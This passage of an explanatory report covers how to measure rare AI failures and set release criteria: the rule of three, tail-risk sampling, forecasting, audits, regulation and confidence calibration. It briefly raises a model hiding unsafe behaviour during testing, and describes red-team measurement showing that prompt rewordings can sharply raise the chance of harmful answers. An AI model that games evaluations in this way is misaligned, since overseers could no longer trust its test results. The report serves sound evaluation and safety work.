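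*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the success rate of attacks on an AI system estimates something only if the researchers state which attempts they are sampling from and what counts as success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that changing the procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling can change a measured harm rate even if the model stays the same.

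Counts of failure modes aren't a reliable way to compare systems either. ProbeAgent found 35 groups of failures for the model GLM-5 and 6 for its successor, GLM-5.2, but Huang, Ma and colleagues caution that these counts are not matched comparisons. The number of groups also depends on how strictly the software separates them. On a set of 961 failures, removing one constraint reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, with 18 trials per configuration on the same five environments, and failure rates ranged from 22% to 94%. These rates don't show how often the agents would fail in everyday use, because the researchers had chosen environments that separated good agents from bad ones.

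Incident reports have the same limitation. Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, but decline to calculate rates without a record of how much the system was used. A search or an incident can prove only that a failure is possible. That may be reason enough to delay a release if the failure is a deleted database, but for a missed payment fraud, the team also needs to know how often it happens, which requires a separate sample of ordinary cases.

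### Failures that nobody imagined

A list of possible failures contains only what the people who wrote it thought of. Shebl and colleagues tested this in two English hospitals, where two teams of staff had each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' lists of failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had missed the type of failure behind nine of them. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

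The sample is small, and hospital staff don't report every incident. But the result suggests that experienced people can overlook ordinary failures, such as an omitted dose, as well as unusual ones. Shebl and colleagues still found the exercise useful for understanding a process, and they advised teams to draw on more than their own experience. Reading the incident database first would have filled the largest gap.

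Huang, Jiang and colleagues used automated search to find many groups of failures that did not appear among the models' errors on existing benchmarks. Their method works only on questions whose answers software can verify. ProbeAgent also relies on a program to check each result. If an agent completes its task but also sends a customer's details to the wrong person, the test will record a success unless the program was written to check for that.

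Monitoring after release can catch some of the remaining failures because it detects symptoms and doesn't need a list of causes. A sudden rise in one shop's block rate would reveal the cents error even if nobody had predicted it. Pan and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the inputs, tool errors, and how often the system abstains or people overrule it. These records can also show when the system has left its operating envelope, for example if fraud rises from 0.2% of payments to 2%. Monitoring also records how much people use the system, a figure that incident reports lack and that is needed to calculate an incident rate.

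Someone has to deal with what the monitors find. In Boston and colleagues' 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,210 marginal findings and 243 critical ones. Sorting by severity sent only the critical ones to people. But the same monitors missed the planted errors, so a lack of findings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Some failures leave little trace. When a bank blocks a genuine payment, it may not learn of the mistake unless the customer complains or someone follows up a sample of blocked payments. Monitoring can also catch a failure too late. It can stop a run of bad payments after the first few, but it can't undo the deletion of a database. For agents, Pan and colleagues therefore want an independent check on every tool call and outside message before it takes effect, run by software that the agent can't switch off.

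## How much testing a low failure rate needs, and how low is low enough

A random sample of ordinary cases can show how often a system fails, provided the sample contains some failures. The payment screener misses 30% of frauds, so one day's 200 frauds include about 60 misses. Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose the same company has an agent that handles 100,000 refund requests a day, and the company worries most about refunds going to the wrong customer. The team tests the agent on 3,000 requests and finds no such refund. The true failure rate may be zero, or just too low to show up in 3,000 tests.

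### The rule of three

If the agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

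p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows 100 wrong refunds a day. The team would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million, or one wrong refund every ten days.

The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tests haven't shown that. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because the bound after n tests without a failure rises from 3/n to 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so a test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 3,000 tests if none fail.

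Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of the 3,000 refund requests came from business customers, the bound on the failure rate for those customers is 3/150, or 2%.

Public safety benchmarks are small by this standard. Kaur calculated how often a flawed model would get a clean result, with no harmful answers, on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would get a clean result in only 0.5% of tests, but a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get one in 59% of tests. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, enough for a clean result to rule out a rate of 1% but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

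### What breaks the rule

**Dependent tests.** Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 refund requests came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the tests are worth about 880 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290.

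Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

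**Tasks with several steps.** *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. In one example, evaluators start the agent ten times at each of a task's four steps, and it never gets past any of them. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 tests support that claim for up to 169 attempts at a step. If the agent keeps its progress, the tests support it for only 10 attempts.

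The difference arises because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. For a small success rate p at each step and B attempts, the chance of finishing is about B × p^4 in the first case and (B × p)^4/24 in the second. Both results assume, and the tests can't confirm, that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points.

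**Failures that the tests don't detect.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before believing that there were none. Software that grades a model's answers needs the same check. If the grader recognises only half of all wrong refunds, 3,000 tests in which it finds none bound the rate at 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

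**Tests unlike real use.** Finding no failures in testing doesn't show how a system handles kinds of request that the tests left out. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is unsurprising, because the benchmarks imitate attackers. They may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

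A company with its own request logs can avoid much of this problem. It could let the refund agent process live requests for 30 days without carrying out its decisions, which would produce the three million cases. Someone would still have to determine which decisions were wrong. That takes little work if software can compare each recipient with the original payment, but a great deal if a person must read every case.

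**The bound applies only to the version that the team tested.** The changes to Claude Code described earlier made its work worse, even though the model stayed the same. The team also needs a fresh sample after a repair. If it finds one wrong refund, fixes the cause and reruns the same 3,000 tests without a failure, it can't claim 3,000 clean tests, because it designed the repair around one of those cases.

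### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even a prompt that looks safe may have a small chance of producing a bad answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always output the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

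Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers reduced the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the difference. They made this unsafe version by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. For each harmful answer, they divided the probability that the original model would produce it by the probability that the unsafe version would. They then averaged these ratios, counting harmless answers as zero, to estimate how often the original model gives a harmful answer.

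For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from that model as from the original. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.05 in 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original would need 10,000 answers, on average, to find one failure.

The unsafe version must still resemble the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, those answers get weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few chance samples. Angell and colleagues therefore tried different strengths of the added pattern, mixed the two models' predictions, and in some settings switched back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates used 500 to 1,000 samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

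The method also showed that rewording a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the chance was 19%.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside customer can't use it on a closed model. It relies on a language model to decide which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason before answering, which leaves out most current agents. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples also can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because those samples would contain few harmful answers or none.

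Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that such estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy. Their method searches the tree of possible answers to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If the software that labels the answers is right, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. This lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

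### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even an exact estimate for each test prompt doesn't cover the prompts that users will send later. A set of 100,000 queries will probably include some that are riskier than any in a test of 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much riskier those queries will be.

The method estimates the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and keeps the ten highest values. If Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, −log Q(n) is expected to follow a power law in n, shrinking by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The method fits a line to the ten values on log-log axes and extends it to larger n.

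Suppose one query in 100 has a chance of failing, p, of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. This tenfold increase in queries divides the size of the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the next tenfold increase does the same, the exponent shrinks to about 2.7, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.2%. For 100,000 queries the forecast is 1.7%. Test results can therefore be used to predict a query that fails quite often, even when no query in the test had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

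Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% were. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

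An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to decide whether a danger needs more work, but it is too coarse to show that a system meets a strict limit. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is no longer true when attackers change their approach. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because they could not check the answer at the scale of a real deployment.

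### Audits that can stop early

Testers who pay experts to check each answer often look at the results as they come in, test further where the system looks weak, and stop when they have seen enough. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because someone who keeps checking will eventually find a "significant" result by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that remains valid when testers work this way.

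The method treats an audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that a system is right at least 80% of the time in every group that makes up 5% or more of cases. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, for each case, picks a group where the system looks weak. The stake doubles if the system is wrong and shrinks by a quarter if it is right. If the system is right exactly 80% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average.

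In a game like this, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however the player bets and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the developer's claim with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the system is wrong in half of the cases the auditor picks, reaching $20 takes about 16 cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on software that extracts facts such as a patient's housing situation from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The quickest audits in their experiments reached a verdict after about 20 cases.

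A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail. It shows only that this auditor, with this budget, didn't find a weak group. In simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before it has used up its preset budget of cases. The method looks for groups with poor accuracy, so it can't show that a wrong refund happens less than once in a million requests.

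### Comparing estimates of rare failures

When methods give different estimates, a team needs to know which to trust. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that common ways of scoring estimates fail when an estimate is zero, because they take its logarithm or divide by it. Methods that search for rare inputs often return zero when the search finds nothing. An earlier remedy adjusted the estimates using the true answers, which nobody has in practice.

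Their own score for an estimate p of a true rate q is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is above about 1.5, a guess ten times too low gives a larger loss than a guess ten times too high.

The best method depended on α, which sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often random text would make a model output a particular word, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When both errors were penalized about equally, their own method was the best on two models and tied on a third. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method did best because its estimates tend to be too high. A team deciding whether to release a dangerous system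 should probably prefer the method that overestimates, but it should set the penalties before it sees the scores. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could take about four billion samples and get close to the true rates. Nobody can make that check on a large commercial model, and the ranking may not hold there.

### Setting the release criterion

A release criterion should follow from the amount of harm that the operator and the people affected can accept. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, the calculation is

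tolerable failure rate = tolerable harmful failures per day ÷ (uses per day × share of failures that nothing stops)

The severity of a failure determines how many such failures are tolerable. Exposure is the number of times the system is used. The chance that a failure goes uncaught depends largely on the system's autonomy, because when a system acts alone, nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

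If the company can accept one wrong refund a day and the agent acts alone, the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to show. If a person approves every refund and catches 90% of the wrong ones, the agent can fail ten times as often, and 30,000 tests are enough. The company would have to measure that 90%. It would also have to make sure that the person's decision takes effect, which didn't happen with the gun alert in Baltimore County.

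Now suppose the agent could also delete the customer database, and the company could accept that at most once in ten years. The tolerable rate is then 1 in 365 million requests. Showing that the agent meets it would take more than a billion tests without a failure, which no test budget covers. The company should instead remove the agent's permission to delete the database, or require an independent check before any deletion, and test that safeguard.

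The criterion must also specify how sure the team wants to be. Suppose the payment screener may miss at most 20% of frauds. If the team wants 95% confidence that the true rate meets this limit, it can accept no more than 30 misses in a sample of 200 frauds (15%). A screener that really misses 18% would fail this test about five times in six, even though it meets the limit. With 2,000 frauds, the team could accept up to 370 misses, and the same screener would pass about 73% of the time. At the example's fraud rate, collecting 2,000 frauds takes ten days of payments, so a team that wants to avoid rejecting good systems has to test for longer.

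### Targets from aviation and functional safety

Aviation is the usual model for setting stricter failure-rate targets for more severe failures. US guidance for large aircraft sets a limit of about 10^−5 per flight-hour for major failures, 10^−7 for hazardous ones and 10^−9 for catastrophic ones. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

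Manufacturers can't demonstrate such rates by testing the finished product. By the rule of three, showing that a product meets a limit of 10^−9 per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine measured failure rates for individual parts with an analysis of how the parts work together. If two independent units each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. For software, where faults come from design rather than wear, the standards mainly require a rigorous development process.

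This reasoning transfers poorly to AI. Two copies of the same model are likely to fail on the same input, so adding a second copy doesn't reduce the failure rate as much as an independent backup would. Navaie also argues that research on keeping advanced AI aligned with human values lacks the failure statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make a specific number meaningful. The units are a problem too, because the refund agent handles about 4,200 requests an hour, so one failure in a billion hours would mean one in about four trillion requests. Navaie drops the aviation figures but keeps the principle behind them, that evidence requirements should become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

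### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article gives a number, so a provider could meet the wording of Article 9 with a lenient threshold, although it must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

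These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment published in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. A provider that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The duties would probably not apply to the payment screener at all, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes the detection of financial fraud.

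Under the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, 2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, organisations should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. The release criterion for the payment screener should include failing safely, because a low miss rate in normal operation doesn't show that it does. A team could require, for example, that no unscored payment above $500 goes through when the scoring service stops.

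### Discipline or false precision

The main argument for a fixed numerical pass mark is that it stops a team from accepting whatever failure rate it measures. Kaur therefore recommends publishing the harm categories, the rates the test should detect and the decision rule before testing.

Kaur also shows how to derive the amount of evidence needed from how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and before testing the model seems equally likely to be either. A series of tests with no failures then justifies release only if an acceptable model is at least 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce that result. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, this takes 915 tests without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

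Calculating the expected number of failures can also prevent overreaction to a single one. In 520 tests, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure is therefore evidence for the lower rate, although a headline about it would suggest the opposite.

Critics reply that the result is only as reliable as its inputs. The 100-to-1 loss ratio and the even odds are judgements, and a team can adjust them until the required sample size is one it can manage. Whether a model passes can also depend on the scoring rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures failure in three ways: the first counts only harmful answers, the second adds other answers that were not refusals, and the third also adds gibberish.

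Navaie goes further, arguing that the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish the denominator of its failure rate. An advanced model might also pass by hiding unsafe behaviour during testing. On this view, a precise figure would give decision-makers confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

Each argument is right for a different kind of failure. The payment screener makes countable errors on a steady stream of similar cases, so setting a pass mark of 20% missed frauds in advance is clearly better than discussing what is acceptable after the results arrive. The 20% figure is debatable, but stating it lets people debate it openly. For the deleted database, a limit of 1 in 365 million would be false precision, so the criterion should specify a tested barrier instead.

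A general-purpose chatbot or agent has failures of both kinds. Its developer can set numerical limits for common failures on a defined set of tasks, as long as meeting those limits is necessary but not sufficient for release.

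## Whether a model's confidence score can be trusted

A system that meets its release criterion will still get some cases wrong, so it needs a way to flag doubtful ones, and most systems use a confidence score. A useful score matches how often the system is right (calibration) and ranks right answers above wrong ones (discrimination), but a score can have either property without the other.

### Ten payments and two models

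Suppose ten payments include two frauds, and two models give each payment a probability of fraud.

| | Score for the two frauds | Score for the eight genuine payments | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes, because 20% of the payments scored 0.2 are fraudulent | No |
| **Model B** | 0.9 | 0.6 | No, because none of the payments scored 0.6 are fraudulent | Yes, perfectly |

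Model A's scores are correct as probabilities, but they don't help choose which payments to block. A threshold of 0.8 on model B's scores blocks both fraudulent payments and no others, but a score of 0.6 from model B is far from a 60% chance of fraud.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading language model, showed a milder version of model B's problem in August 2026. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because these were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. The estimates had an AUC of 0.71, meaning that a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71%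 of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

A mathematician could therefore use these estimates to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many would be solved. The test probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high. There were also only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

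### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the scores into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6. They compare the average score in each bin with the share of its cases that were positive, and weight the gaps by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average score in bin − share of positives in bin|

The ECE ignores discrimination, so model A gets a perfect result of zero, while model B's ECE is 0.2 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.8 × |0.6 − 0| = 0.50. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all of model B's scores fall into one bin, its ECE drops to 0.46, because scores that are too low for the frauds partly cancel scores that are too high for the genuine payments.

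For rare events, the weighting can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 100 of the day's 100,000 payments score about 0.8, close to the blocking threshold, and only 40 of them are fraudulent. The gap between the score and the actual fraud rate is 0.4, but it adds only 0.0004 to the ECE. The maximum calibration error, which Rothblum and Yona (2022) use in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, is the largest gap in any bin, so it would be at least 0.4 here. But a bin with very few cases can show a large gap by chance.

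The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a single figure doesn't show which of them is causing a poor result. Model A scores 0.16 and model B 0.29, so model A gets the better score even though it can't find any fraud. The Brier score also depends on the base rate. In the running example, where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a screener that gives every payment a score of zero has a Brier score of 0.002.

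A team should report calibration and discrimination separately. Rabanser and colleagues did this and found that newer agents had improved more clearly in calibration than in discrimination.

### What recalibration can repair

A team could fix model B by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.6 with 0, but no such replacement would help model A. In practice, the team learns the replacements from held-out data (labelled cases not used to train the model).

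Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. For two outcomes, this is the same as dividing the log-odds:

new ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = old ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T

A temperature (T) above 1 makes a model's probabilities less extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o needed a T of 4.1 on factual questions, which would turn a 98% confidence in one of two options into 72%. DeepSeek needed a T of 29.3, which would turn the same 98% into 53%.

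Isotonic regression instead sorts the held-out cases by score and fits a step function that never decreases. For example, if half of the payments scored 0.9 are fraudulent, 0.9 becomes about 0.5. This method can correct more complicated errors, but it needs more data because it estimates many steps rather than one number.

Neither method can move a fraud above a genuine payment that originally scored higher. Isotonic regression can at most give them the same score. When Kumaran and colleagues applied it to the confidence that four language models stated in words, ECE fell from 0.16–0.27 to about 0.03 or less, but AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Poor discrimination is therefore more serious than poor calibration, and a team should check for it first.

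Recalibration also goes out of date. Rothblum and Yona regard some miscalibration as unavoidable, partly because the cases a system handles in use differ from those in the data. If only the fraud rate has changed, a simple adjustment can correct the scores, but a new kind of fraud requires new labelled data.

### Five sources of confidence in language models

Developers train a fraud screener to output a probability, but a language model outputs text, so a team using one has to choose where the confidence score will come from.

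| Source | How a team gets the score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model gave to each word of its answer | Almost none, but many commercial providers don't release them |
| Stated percentage | Ask for a number along with the answer | A few more words |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Several full answers, plus software to compare their meaning |
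| Self-check | Show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right | One more short call |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Little to run, but it needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. Testing one of these confidence scores therefore doesn't show whether the other is calibrated.

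Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't penalise an answer for being long. This score measures how likely the wording is, so a correct answer that the model could phrase in many ways may score low.

The score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.15 and the AUC was 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the figures were 0.73 and 0.76. The models' stated percentages had an AUC of 0.70, which beat the token score in the first case but not the second. Which of the two measures did better clearly changed with the prompt in 8 of the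 20 combinations of model and question set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can also make token probabilities less well calibrated.

The quality of models' confidence scores varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. One volunteer is too few for a reliable comparison with people, but the differences between models are large enough to matter to a buyer.

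Small models' confidence scores are particularly unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Kim and Kang also gave models ready-made answers to rate, and the stated percentages barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

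Agreement between samples rests on the idea that a model which is guessing will guess differently each time. Simple matching would treat "30 days" and "a period of thirty days" as a disagreement, so semantic entropy compares meanings instead. In the version that *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

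where p is the share of the total probability that falls in each group. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers a question about its returns policy ten times, and the answers count equally. If eight answers mean 30 days and two mean 14 days, the entropy is 0.50. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed.

This method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a chatbot always invents the same refund policy, its sampled answers have zero entropy, even though every customer who asks gets the wrong answer. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of four models on three sets of factual questions, confirmed that errors repeated across samples are harder to detect than errors that appear in only some of them.

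For a self-check, the model reads its own answer and replies "true" or "false", and the probability of "true" becomes the confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It worked very well for one of them, Qwen-7B, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The AUC was 0.89, against 0.56 for token probabilities averaged over the length of the answer. If the model started with the questions it was most confident about and stopped when its error rate reached 10%, the self-check would let it answer 46% of the questions, compared with less than 1% for the averaged token score.

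Much of that advantage came from comparing against a weak baseline. Adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities, instead of averaging them, gave an AUC of 0.75 and let the model answer 33% of the questions, without a second call. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, this sum had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the self-check. Another model, TinyLlama, had a self-check AUC of only 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the self-check raised a third model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.62.

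One plausible explanation is that checking an answer can catch a slip in reasoning, but a misconception from training affects the check as much as the answer. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. The results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so a team using a large model to write free text would need to run its own comparison.

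A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can produce a confidence score before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activity of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded just after each model had processed a question. Probes trained on trivia also predicted whether the models would answer other kinds of factual question correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

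But a probe may be detecting something that a team could measure more easily. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined models that had to write out conclusions. Ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The wrong answers were often fragments. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that probes used early in a model's reasoning added little once the difficulty of the question was known, although they could still distinguish between two answers to the same question. A team should compare any probe with answer length and question difficulty before relying on it.

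### Whether models act on their confidence

A model could have useful confidence signals and still answer every question, even when its confidence is low. To test for this, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured their confidence from token probabilities after temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

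The researchers fitted a curve relating confidence to the chance of abstaining:

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × difficulty

The abstention point is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. It was about 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen 80B and 74% for DeepSeek. A company that swapped one model for another without changing the prompt could therefore get very different behaviour.

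To test whether confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers added a pattern to Gemma's internal activity, derived by comparing high-confidence answers with low-confidence ones. Without any change, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Strengthening the pattern cut this to 7%, and reversing it raised it to 66.5%.

In the last part of the study, the prompt told each of four models to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it exactly. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the prompt used for the other models, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best, so the result shows only that Gemma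 can follow such an instruction, not that it usually will. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose.

Acting on a model's confidence doesn't help much when that confidence is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4o was allowed to abstain, it declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. All the models answered without reasoning first, so these results may understate what newer models can do. Still, a team that needs a firm threshold should use ordinary software to compare a tested confidence score with the threshold, rather than put the threshold in a prompt.

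### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

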